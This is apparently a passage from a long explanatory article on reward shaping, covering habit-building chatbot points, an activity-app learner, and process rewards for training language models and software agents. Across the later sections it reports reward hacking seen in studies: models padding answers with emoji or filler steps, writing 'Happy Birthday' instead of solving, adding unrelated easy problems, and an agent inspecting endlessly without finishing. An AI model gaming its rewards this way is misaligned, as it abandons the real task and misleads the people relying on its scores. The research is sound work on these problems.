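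Sukumar and colleagues doubt that unpaid points would work against temptation. They compare offering such points to promising savers a large television and never delivering it, and expect such promises to lose their appeal quickly. A chatbot trial in late 2021 tested unpaid points for three weeks.

### Nine points for a glass of water

In that trial, published in 2024, Lieder and colleagues used a chatbot to help people build a habit of drinking water at a chosen moment, such as the first bite of lunch. The state in their model is the habit's strength, s, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each success raises s by a tenth of the gap to 1, and each lapse lowers it by a tenth. Drinking the water takes an effort of 1 − s, so it gets easier as the habit grows, while a lapse takes no effort. The habit's benefit arrives when s passes 0.9.

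A success at strength s therefore costs 1 − s and adds (1 − s)/10 to the strength. The effort is always ten times the strength gained, so the effort still to come is about ten times the strength still missing:

V*(s) ≈ benefit of the habit − 10 × (0.9 − s)

The model has no discounting, so the points are the change in V*, multiplied by 13 and rounded. A success is worth 1 − s before scaling, and a lapse costs about s. (The exact penalty varies slightly around this figure, because reaching 0.9 takes a whole number of successes.)

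The chatbot estimates the habit's initial strength from the previous week. Someone who drank the water on two days out of seven starts at 2/7. They then earn 13 × 5/7, or about 9 points, for a success and lose 13 × 2/7, or about 4 points, for a lapse. As the habit grows stronger, they earn less for each success and lose more for each lapse.

But at any strength s, a success scores about 13 points more than a lapse, because 13 × (1 − s) + 13 × s = 13. A flat award of 13 points for every success, with nothing deducted for a lapse, would create the same gap. A myopic user who compares only today's two options would therefore behave the same under both systems, unless losing points hurts more than failing to win them.

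The formula also does little to help someone with no habit (s = 0) get started. If a user values the points at exactly the rate that offsets the effort, a success has a net value of zero, and so does a lapse, since there is no habit to weaken. The model includes no penalty for waiting, so this user loses nothing by starting tomorrow, and the same is true the next day. A discount factor below 1 would create a reason to start today.

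### Three more days in twenty-one

The trial compared three versions of the chatbot. In all three, people chose when to drink, set an intention and reported each day whether they had kept it. The first version included only these steps. The second added daily reminders and messages such as "That's wonderful!", and the third added the points as well.

Over 21 days, people who received points reported drinking as intended on an average of 14.71 days, about a quarter more than the average of 11.64 in each of the two control groups. Reminders and praise without points made no detectable difference.

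The paper is inconsistent about how many people were in each group:

| Group | Abstract | Recruitment section | Analysis section: kept / original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, reminders and praise | 43 | 43 | 42 / 48 |
| Reminders and praise | 48 | 48 | 39 / 43 |
| Daily reports only | 51 | 41 | 37 / 41 |

The 51 is probably a misprint for 41, since the recruitment section gives a total of 132. The analysis section swaps the 43 and the 48, and it is unclear which version is right. The main analysis covers 118 people whichever numbers are correct, so the discrepancies barely affect the result.

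The statistical method matters more. The paper reports p-values of 0.001 or less from a Poisson regression, which assumes the variance of a count is about equal to its mean. In the points group the mean was about 15 and the variance about 43, so the method makes the result look more certain than it is. A simple comparison of the averages, using the reported spreads, gives p-values of roughly 0.03. The effect may well be real, but the evidence for it is modest.

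It is also unclear how random the assignment to groups was. The paper refers to random assignment, but the researchers recruited each group through a separate listing on the research platform Prolific. The groups did not differ detectably in the strength of their habits at the start.

A larger problem is that nobody checked whether people drank the water. People in the points group earned points by tapping "Yes, I did!" and lost them by admitting a lapse, while answers in the control groups didn't affect a score. This made a false report an easier way to get a high score than drinking. If people in the points group falsely reported success on three of the 21 days, that would account for the whole difference. A water bottle that recorded its own use would have removed this doubt.

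The points group also used the chatbot on more days than the group that received only reminders and praise. If days without a report counted as failures, missing reports account for some of the difference between these two groups. They do not explain the difference between the points group and the group with daily reports only, because those two groups used the chatbot about equally often.

### When the points stop

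If the reports were accurate, the points group should have built stronger habits. In Lieder and colleagues' model, someone who starts with a habit strength of 0.26, roughly the average in this trial, would reach about 0.65 after 21 days at the points group's success rate and about 0.52 at the control groups' rate. But the groups' scores on a habit strength questionnaire did not differ significantly at the end of the 21 days or almost three weeks later.

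The groups' behaviour afterwards did not differ significantly either. In the week before the trial, people had drunk as intended on an average of 1.8 days. In the two weeks after the points stopped, the average across all groups was just over five days. Setting an intention and keeping a record may have been enough to produce this improvement, but the trial had no group that did neither, so it cannot rule out other causes.

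Lieder and colleagues point out that they had fewer than 30 complete data sets per group and that the small differences favoured the points, so they could have missed a lasting benefit. The trial was also short. In their model, a person starting from zero needs 22 successes in a row to pass the target of 0.9, and the trial allowed only 21.

Larger studies of physical activity suggest that a small benefit can last. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity*, a meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations 12 to 24 weeks after the programmes ended, which was not statistically significant. A sensitivity analysis gave a statistically significant effect of 0.15. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity* found an effect of 0.20 among people with cardiovascular disease after an average of two and a half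 months.

Individual trials show the fading more clearly. In *Harnessing technology and gamification to increase adult physical activity*, a step competition between teams increased activity while it lasted but brought no extra benefit after it ended. In *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a trial with overweight veterans, a game with financial incentives added about 1,200 steps a day. After the programme, the difference fell to 564 steps and was no longer significant. The game without incentives had no significant effect during or after the programme.

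The effects of money alone do not seem to last much longer. *Personal financial incentives for changing habitual health-related behaviors* found that the effects persisted for two to three months after payments stopped, but not beyond that.

Keeping rewards going for longer and then reducing them instead of stopping them may help. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* examined an app that cut its payments by 90 per cent after rewarding people for more than a year. Daily steps fell by only about 100 to 300, or 10 to 25 per cent of the original gain. However, the study covered only the eight weeks after the cut, and people were still earning something.

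### A program that must not chase the next response

An app that encourages a habit can be short-sighted too. Suppose a program decides when to suggest a walk, and learns from the number of steps the user takes in the next few hours. If each message produces a few more steps, the program may send as many as it can until people stop opening the app.

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, designed a system to avoid this. They planned it for a trial, due to start in autumn 2026, in which about 75 heart patients would use it for 36 weeks. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the system decides whether to send a suggestion. Its reward is a weekly measure of how pleasant the person finds being active, which Liu and colleagues chose because people who enjoy activity are more likely to keep it up.

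In the model, a suggestion can get the person moving and make them look forward to the next time. It can also be a burden that makes the app seem less useful, which makes the person feel worse about activity a week later. The program therefore has to account for effects beyond the current week. In simulations, a weekly discount factor of 0.9 worked better than 0.5, which gives little weight to anything more than two weeks ahead.

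Liu and colleagues also use potential-based shaping, with the app's estimated usefulness to the person as the potential. Suppose a week of frequent messages lowers this estimate from 2 to 1.5. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 1.5 − 2 = −0.65, compared with −0.2 if the estimate had stayed at 2. Shaping therefore lowers the program's reward by 0.45 immediately for a harm that would otherwise affect it a week later.

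Despite its name, this estimate mostly measures engagement. When the researchers fitted it to data from an earlier trial, it gave no weight to people's own answers about whether the app was useful. It depended instead on whether they completed daily surveys, opened the app and wore their activity tracker. A plain bonus for engagement might lead a program to pester people, but potential-based shaping cancels the bonus when engagement falls again.

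In the simulations, shaping alone did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Twelve decisions still shared a single weekly reward, so it was hard to determine which messages had helped. Liu and colleagues then added a method that divides the weekly reward among the twelve decisions based on what happened after each one, such as the number of steps taken in the next four hours. Only this version beat random sending, partly by moving suggestions to the morning.

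The gain was small except in a simulation where suggestions had a strong effect on immediate steps. The method uses the next response as evidence of which messages worked, but its goal is still to improve the weekly measure. The shaping theorem does not guarantee that a learned division of the reward is accurate. If the division gives too much credit to messages that produce a quick walk, the program could again favour the next response over the person's long-term enjoyment. The simulated patients came from models of only 28 people over 12 weeks, so they offer limited evidence about whether this would happen over 36 weeks.

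## Language models rewarded for each step of an answer

The physical activity app had to divide one weekly reward among twelve decisions. Developers who train language models to reason face the same problem, because a solution to a maths problem can have dozens of steps but only the final answer is easy to check.

The simplest approach is an outcome reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The widely used training method group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each solution's reward with the average for its group and gives every word in the solution the same credit. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that this equal credit penalises the good steps of a solution that goes wrong only at the end.

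A process reward also scores each step. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge partial solutions using human judgements or automatic labels. For automatic labels, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

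*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes scores for a step's correctness from scores for its value, which is the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Value scores resemble V*, but they usually assume that a particular model will continue the solution, whereas V* assumes the best possible continuation. The survey also finds that process reward models are often better than outcome models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in training, where a model can change its answers to suit the scores.

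### Ten steps that earn more than four

Suppose a process reward model estimates the chance of a right answer. The estimate is 0.5 for the question alone. A correct solution has four steps, scoring 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A padded solution restates the question nine times, scoring 0.6 each time, and then gives a wrong answer, which scores 0.2.

| Process reward for the whole answer | Correct, four steps | Padded and wrong, ten steps |
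|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the changes in score | 0.4 | −0.3 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded answer earns more than the correct one. Adding an outcome reward of 1 raises the correct answer's total to 4.0, which still does not exceed the padded answer's total, and each further restatement adds another 0.6 to the padded answer.

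The changes in score add up to the last score minus the initial 0.5, so the nine restatements together earn only 0.1. This is nearly potential-based shaping, which also requires the final potential to be zero in any task that ends. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates this condition for language models. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts 0.9 from the correct answer's total and 0.2 from the padded answer's, which brings both to −0.5. The two answers then differ only in outcome reward, so the best policy is the same as without shaping.

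The model pads its answer only because training maximises the total reward across all steps, and each restatement adds to that total. A myopic model would instead continue the solution after the first step, because the next step of the solution scores 0.7 and another restatement scores 0.6. The problem is the rewards, as it was when the manager paid for revised drafts.

### Clipped scores and differences

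Gao and colleagues saw this happen in 2024 with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which initially solved 24.9 per cent of the competition maths problems in the MATH test set. Rewarding it only for right answers raised this to 30.6 per cent. When they added the sum of the scores for each step to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems.

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote several sensible steps, followed by many that contained only an emoji or a word such as "ready". Each of these later steps scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, but the total reward for the response reached 146, compared with 5 for a correct answer. Subtracting a fixed amount for each step, or dividing the scores by the number of steps, still favoured some kinds of repetition.

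Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the correct answer above would get −0.1 and the padded one −1.4. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, but Clip does not telescope and can change which answer is best. The model can avoid a penalty by leaving out a necessary step that scores below the threshold.

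The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, leaving out the score of the last step. These rewards add up to the first step's score, which is 0.6 for both answers above, so padding an answer with extra steps earns no extra reward. Delta subtracts in the opposite order from potential-based shaping, so its total depends on the model's first step, while the total left by shaping depends only on the question.

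The difference also matters later in the solution, because training credits each step with the rewards from that point onward. Under Delta, these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a right answer. Training therefore counts only the current step's process score, as a myopic chooser would, but still gives full weight to the outcome. This stops the padding, but training can favor a step that scores 0.3 more than another even if it lowers the chance of a right answer by up to 6 percentage points, since the reward for a right answer is 5 and 0.06 × 5 = 0.3.

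Clip and Delta together raised the small model's accuracy to 31.4 per cent, compared with 30.6 per cent when it was rewarded for right answers alone. Across Gao and colleagues' six models, the effect on MATH ranged from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. The remedies prevented the collapse, but these results give little reason to add process rewards when a program can check the answers.

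### Judging an answer by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes another way a language model can exploit summed scores. The process reward model gave negative scores to wrong steps, so a long answer did not automatically earn more. But it gave high scores to preliminary thinking, and the language model learned to think about a problem without solving it. Training collapsed after 25 rounds. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by round 80.

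Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that lowest score as its credit, and later steps receive none. In practice, they approximate this with a weighted sum that gives lower scores much larger weights. With their settings, the correct answer in the example would get 0.65 and the padded one 0.26, close to the minimums of 0.6 and 0.2.

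This kept training stable for more than 200 rounds. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest process score only | 49.3% |
| Lowest process score, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The combined reward had a 5-point advantage over rewarding right answers alone, but about nine tenths of it came from one test, AMC23, where the scores imply 33 right answers out of 40 instead of 24. On two other models the advantage was 3.8 and 2.7 points. Cheng and colleagues reported the best version of each model saved during training, which tends to make unstable methods look better than they are. Faster training may matter more, since models trained with process rewards reached the same accuracy on one of the tests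 in about 30 per cent as many rounds.

Using the lowest step score as the total keeps it within the range of a single score, so padding cannot raise it, but a longer answer has more chances to include a low score. This method does not telescope or preserve the best policy. After about 270 rounds of training with process rewards alone, the language model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scored these replies highly because it reads from left to right, so its scores could not reflect that no solution would follow. In the example, a single polite remark that scored 0.9 would beat the correct answer's 0.6.

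Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, because a polite remark never earns the outcome reward. But in another run with twice the weight on process rewards, training collapsed within five rounds after the model started producing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker marked as correct.

### From 19 steps to 39, or to one

An average of the scores does not grow with the number of steps, so it might seem safer than a sum. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested an average in *ScalePRM*. They first built a process reward model without known answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote of these checks decided whether each step was correct.

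They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one version, 40 per cent of the reward came from the share of steps that the process reward model rated correct, and 60 per cent from its rating of the whole solution. The solutions grew steadily longer. The solution to one problem had 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270, because Qwen had begun to split simple arithmetic into several steps. Both solutions reached the right answer.

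Padding raises an average by diluting mistakes. If one step of a four-step solution is wrong, 75 per cent of the steps are correct. Adding six trivial correct steps raises that share to 90 per cent, which adds 0.06 to the reward. A solution without mistakes gains nothing from extra steps, so the model probably learned to pad on problems that it got partly wrong.

Another version had the opposite effect, and the language model learned to put its entire solution into one step. Each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps, and each wrong step lost the same amount, so a fully correct solution earned 1 in total, however many steps it had. But training compared each step's reward with the average over all steps, so it favored a single step worth 1 over ten steps worth 0.1 each. The process reward model still tried to divide the single step into parts, but it usually marked the first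 part correct, and the language model received the full reward.

Rahman and colleagues recommend basing the reward only on the process reward model's final verdict, instead of rewarding each step. The process reward model still explains its judgement of each step. Strict format rules are also necessary. Without them, the language model learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve, and it received the full reward for that problem while its accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

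With these rules, average accuracy on six tests rose from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent, while training on known right answers raised it to 43.9 per cent. This is encouraging for problems without known answers. As a remedy for padding, however, the method in effect returns to an outcome reward. It has no step rewards that could telescope, and the best policy is to write whatever the process reward model will accept, whether or not it is correct.

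A fourth version did use the judgements of individual steps, withholding credit from correct steps in failed solutions and from wrong steps in successful ones. It averaged 44.0 per cent on three of the tests, compared with 41.1 per cent for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty for extra steps, its solutions also kept getting longer. The process reward model found few of the mistakes in very long solutions, so almost every step kept its credit.

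Other papers report similar failures. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques by matching human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critique many times, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of a wide range of process rewards helped at any of three model sizes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) still describes training with process reward models as an open problem because of reward hacking.

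### Rewarding a better chance of success

More recent methods come closer to potential-based shaping because they reward changes in the estimated chance of a right answer. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measured how much a partial solution helps six small language models. If a small model solves a problem in three of eight attempts alone and in five of eight when it starts from the partial solution, the gain is 0.25. They trained a scoring model to rank partial solutions by these gains, then rewarded each new part of an answer by the change it made to the score.

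Rewarding these changes alone gave an average accuracy of 57.2 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for rewarding only right answers and 58.1 per cent for rewarding both. Two other scoring models, one for correctness and one for value, were also used to provide process rewards. With each, accuracy rose at first, but the answers then became longer and worse, and accuracy ended at 47.9 and 48.8 per cent respectively. The three scoring models were trained to predict different things, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rewarding changes. The results suggest that a score for value can also fail if the estimates are easy to exploit.

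Rewarding each step for the change in estimated accuracy can bring back the sparse rewards that process rewards were meant to fix. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) found that most steps left the estimate unchanged and so earned nothing. Its method looks a few steps ahead and gives the earlier step a discounted share of the next significant change. But several steps can then earn a reward for the same improvement, so the rewards no longer add up to the overall change in estimated accuracy.

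In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They argue that this guarantee is a disadvantage if the original reward ignores how long an answer is. They use the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) but lower γ from 1 towards 0.9 as a passage gets longer. A long passage that leaves the chance of success at 0.8 scores 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. If the chance stays at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01, so the model loses little by exploring while it is stuck. Across three models, accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and answers were about 30 per cent shorter.

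Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method that rewards each passage according to the gap between the final result and the chance of success at that point. A model could lower its own chances and then earn more for recovering, which is the same flaw as in the bicycle example.

A reward with the right form may still lack the full guarantee in practice. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a model when using a tool improves its provisional answer, uses the shaping theorem only to justify the form of its reward. One reason is that its training applies the reward to whole answers and compares each answer with others in the same group. Exact shaping would not change this comparison, because every answer to the same question would receive the same −0.5, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average.

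The changes are therefore useful only if they affect the credit for individual steps. Singh and colleagues tested this by dividing each solution into six parts and having the model finish it four times from each of the five cuts. Each part received credit for the change in the success rate from its start to its end, in addition to the usual credit for the final answer. These credits are much like the exact scores for the three-day report.

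Rewarding each step gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than outcome rewards did after the same number of updates. But the extra attempts made up 91 per cent of all generated text. For the same amount of text, training on outcomes alone allowed 584 updates instead of 50, and accuracy was 14.3 points higher. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points higher. Singh and colleagues tried four variants in a longer experiment, and none beat outcome rewards in the same training time, although the closest two trailed by only 1.1 points.

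The weight given to the process reward also matters. In a separate experiment with a large weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent, even though the process reward still pushed the model in a direction that should have improved accuracy. Singh and colleagues think that training optimized the process reward too strongly.

Most comparisons in these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, and the drawbacks may not always outweigh the benefit. VinePPO, an earlier method that also estimates value from repeated attempts, outperformed GRPO in its developers' tests. VinePPO used nine attempts at every step and started from models already fine-tuned for the task.

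## Software agents rewarded for progress on long tasks

A language model agent uses software tools, reads the results and acts again, often for dozens of turns. If only the final result earns a reward, all those turns share a single score. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested whether rewarding individual turns helps an agent learn to edit film trailers.

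The researchers made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. Depending on the task, the agent had to choose the shots for part of a trailer, put them in order, trim them, or add sound and transitions to a finished sequence of shots. It had up to 100 turns to inspect frames, analyse audio and run editing software. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. It trained on 716 of the tasks for 50 updates, making eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. It was then tested on the other 81 tasks, which came from six films not used in training.

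The outcome reward ranged from 0 to 1. For choosing and ordering shots, it measured agreement with the released trailer. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined part of the reward for trimming and all of it for sound and transitions. An attempt without a valid result scored zero.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, provided the process reward. It scored every turn three times, giving 1 for useful new information, a verified correction or a real advance in the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or pointless repetition. Training combined the two rewards into a credit for each turn, which determined whether the agent became more or less likely to act that way again:

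credit = outcome credit + weight × process credit

The outcome credit compares the whole attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The process credit compares a turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in those attempts. Each is the difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation.

One version of the agent trained on outcomes alone. A second had a fixed weight of 0.5 on the process credit. In a third, the weight stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then faded to zero by update 30.

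| Test result | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Faded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts that hit a limit on turns or text | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

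With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. In the test, the fixed-weight agent took 82 turns on average, compared with 45 for the agent trained on outcomes alone, and made about three times as many tool calls. It often ran out of turns before committing to a result. It scored 0.482 for choosing shots, while selecting every available clip would have scored 0.478.

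Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habits, such as inspecting pictures and reconsidering earlier choices, helped at first. Later the agent overused them and had too few turns left to finish.

### How finishing can lose credit

This could happen under the formula for credit. Suppose that four of eight attempts at a task succeed equally well and the other four score zero. Every turn of a successful attempt then has an outcome credit of 0.94. On turn 30, one successful attempt writes its answer to a file, which the judge model classes as routine work and scores 0. The other seven attempts inspect another frame and score 1. Writing the answer therefore has a process credit of −2.47. Adding half of that, −1.24, to the outcome credit gives a total of −0.30, so training makes the agent less likely to write its answer at that point, even though doing so led to success.

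The process credit for a turn does not depend on anything that happens later, so this part of the training is myopic. Looking further ahead would not have solved the problem, because an agent that maximised the sum of its process scores would also have kept inspecting, earning 100 points for 100 useful looks. The repetition penalty applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command, with matching output, for three turns in a row, so the agent could avoid it by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

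Delay also didn't reduce the agent's reward until the agent reached the limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all language model training uses a discount factor of 1. With that factor, a trailer delivered on turn 95 is worth as much as one delivered on turn 30, whereas the writer of the three-day report lost a little with every idle day.

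### Fading the process reward

Fading the weight to zero prevented most of the damage. On the first three kinds of task, the average score was 0.568, close to the 0.559 for outcome reward alone. On sound and transitions, it was 0.293 compared with 0.201, a relative gain of about 45 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues offer a possible reason why the process reward helped most with sound and transitions. Giving every turn equal credit is least informative when an attempt contains many good turns and many bad ones. The judge model rated 17 per cent of the untrained agent's turns on sound and transitions as good and 36 per cent as bad. In the other tasks, good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one.

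Once the process reward's weight reaches zero, only the outcome reward remains, so the process reward no longer affects which policy is best, whatever its form. The agent can still keep useful habits from the earlier stage. In the test, the agent trained with the fading process reward looked at 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the agent trained on outcomes alone.

It is hard to know when to fade the reward. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 for the fade after seeing how the fixed-weight run developed, and started the faded version from that run's agent at update 20. Another task might need a different schedule. They also trained each version only once and tested sound and transitions on 26 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

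More detailed feedback did not by itself raise the agent's score. In another experiment, the agent learned to match, word by word, the predictions of a copy of itself that had extra information. The agent scored 0.277, slightly below its score before training, when the copy could see reference answers, and only 0.044 when the copy received suggestions for each turn.

### Why a single score at the end teaches slowly

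Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each turn right, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 60-turn task is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If training compares eight attempts at a time, all eight will fail in about 69 per cent of cases. Every attempt then earns zero reward, so the comparison provides no information about which turns were better.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that an agent with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would waste 92 per cent of its groups of eight attempts, because all eight would fail. A group with one success is only slightly more informative, because the seven failures all get the same negative credit, whether they nearly finished or achieved nothing.

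Rewarding sub-goals makes it possible to tell failed attempts apart. But Yang and colleagues point out that every added reward gives the agent something new to exploit, while a single reward at the end offers fewer opportunities.

### A bonus for checking, and a constant for every policy

In Yi and Song's example of such exploitation, an agent chooses once between submitting its work, which leads to a good result worth 1, and checking it, which leads to a bad result worth 0. A bonus of 1.5 for checking makes checking the best policy. The video agent's reward for useful inspection was similar, since the agent could earn it whether or not it still had time to finish.

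Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero cannot do this, because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same constant. Any small change to an agent's behaviour therefore changes the shaped and original returns by the same amount, so a learner that could average over unlimited attempts would make the same changes with or without shaping. Real learners have only a few attempts to learn from, so shaping can help them identify good individual steps sooner.

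A misleading potential can slow learning for the same reason. The theorem does not determine which policy an agent will have reached when training stops, so two agents could share an optimal policy and still perform very differently after 50 updates.

Yi and Song trained a controller that decides when a language model should look something up, check its work, revise it or submit. They left the language model unchanged and rewarded only the final result. They trained the controller on recorded attempts, giving more weight to those that ended with better results than other attempts at the same task.

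Across six areas of work, the number of test attempts that included a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. Accuracy on coding tasks rose from 71.2 to 81.2 per cent, while forcing a check every time brought no improvement. On a customer service test, the controller added 18.2 points and forced checks added 0.1. This suggests that an outcome reward can teach an agent when checking is worthwhile, without a bonus for checking.

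The benefit was uneven, however. In five of the eight settings, accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction. On research tasks, the share of attempts submitted too early rose by 25 percentage points. The controller can learn only patterns that already appear in the recordings, so the approach needs some good attempts to start with.

### A language model's guess as the potential

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) aim to use a language model's guidance without having to trust it. The model divides an instruction into sub-goals, such as finding a mug and then rinsing it, and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. If the score is used as a potential, errors of any size in it should not change the optimal policies.

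Hounwanou and colleagues tested four potentials for reward shaping on a problem with three states. The best policy stayed the same in every case, even with a deliberately misleading potential whose values were 10 to 20 times as large as the task's own reward.

But their formula loses the guarantee when the sub-goal changes. Suppose the agent has just found the mug, and its position scores 1 for finding the mug and 0.2 for rinsing it. Ignoring discounting, the formula adds 1 when the agent arrives and subtracts only 0.2 on the next step. The agent keeps the other 0.8, so it could earn more by completing many easy sub-goals than by taking a quicker route to the goal. Adding the position's score for the new sub-goal on arrival, here 0.2 instead of 1, fixes this because the next step subtracts the same amount.

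The three-state problem could not reveal this fault because its potentials did not depend on sub-goals. It also had only one ending, so it did not test what happens when different endings have different potentials.

Hounwanou and colleagues also ran a small training trial, but without reward shaping, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. It is therefore unknown whether their scores would speed up learning.

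### Sub-goals on websites

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) tested a learned potential more fully on web tasks. They examined why agents fail at jobs such as finding a place on a map or copying the address of a code repository. In all three models they compared, agents most often failed by getting stuck partway and repeating the same actions.

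Gemini-2.5-pro listed sub-goals for each task and checked which ones an agent completed. The share completed was a good guide to success. If one successful and one failed attempt were picked at random, the successful one would have the higher share about 84 per cent of the time. But 40 per cent of successful attempts had skipped at least one sub-goal, so a reward that required every sub-goal would have penalised valid solutions.

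Their training method, MiRA, uses a second model to predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1. This model learns from successful attempts, in which progress rises steadily between one completed sub-goal and the next. Suppose an agent finishes a task in nine steps, completing the first of three sub-goals at step 2 and the second at step 4. Its progress is one third at step 2, one half at step 3 and two thirds at step 4. Even if the agent completes the last sub-goal at step 6, progress does not reach 1 until step 9. The agent therefore still earns some reward for the final steps needed to confirm and submit the result, whereas the video agent earned none for writing out its answer.

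At each step during training, the agent receives a reward proportional to the change in predicted progress. Wang and colleagues describe this as a practical relaxation of potential-based shaping. The predictions keep changing as training continues. The formula also does not reset the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, so the agent keeps some reward for an attempt that fails after good progress.

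Gemma3-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, solved 43.0 per cent of 165 test tasks after training with MiRA, and 35.1 per cent after training with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only final success. The difference is about 13 tasks. Some of it may come from Gemini's knowledge of websites, which MiRA passes on through the sub-goals, rather than from rewarding the model sooner. But Gemini itself solved only 23.0 per cent of the tasks, so it seems to have been better at naming sub-goals than at reaching them.

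Sub-goals also helped without any reward. When Gemini kept a checklist of sub-goals and reviewed which ones it had completed as it worked, its success rate rose to 32.1 per cent. Part of the benefit of sub-goals may be the information they provide, as with points on a to-do list.

### Letting partial progress count

Hu and colleagues deliberately give up invariance. Their training set, Tev-Gym, contains 1,170 computing and maths tasks. A program makes each task by creating a complete and correct version of the data, then damaging the files that the agent receives. In one task, the agent must build a clean sales database from six months of messy retail records. Because the program has the correct state for every stage, it can score the agent's files after each turn without a judge model.

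The progress score, Φ, runs from 0 to 1. Each stage of the work has a weight, and a stage's credit cannot exceed the credit for any stage it depends on. An agent that has reconciled only half the sales records can earn at most half the credit for loading them into the database. Hu and colleagues also reject a task unless 14 attempts to game its score all earn zero.

Each turn earns 0.25 times the change in Φ. These changes telescope, and Φ starts at zero, so the total for an attempt is

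total reward = (1 for submitting a correct result) + 0.25 × final Φ

The agent therefore gains nothing by undoing and repeating work, so this reward avoids the flaw in the bicycle's reward. Exact shaping would also subtract the final potential, which Hu and colleagues do not do.

They leave the final potential in because of groups in which every attempt fails. With exact shaping, each of the eight attempts in such a group would earn a total of zero, and the group would again provide no information. Looking at single turns would not help much either, because the rewards of a failed attempt from any turn onward would add up to −0.25 times the progress already made, whatever the agent did next. Wiewiora showed that exact shaping acts as a first guess at the value of each state, but training that only compares attempts does not store such values, so it cannot benefit from the guess. With the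 final potential left in, a failed attempt that reaches 0.8 progress earns 0.2 and one that reaches 0.3 earns 0.075, so training can favour the attempt that made more progress.

Rewarding progress can lead training to favour the wrong policy. Suppose a bold approach succeeds 10 per cent of the time and otherwise produces nothing useful. Its average reward is 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. A cautious approach that never succeeds but always reaches a progress score of 0.9 earns 0.225, so training favours it. The weight of 0.25 on progress limits the harm, because progress cannot make up for a success rate more than 25 percentage points lower. Any successful attempt also earns more than any failed one.

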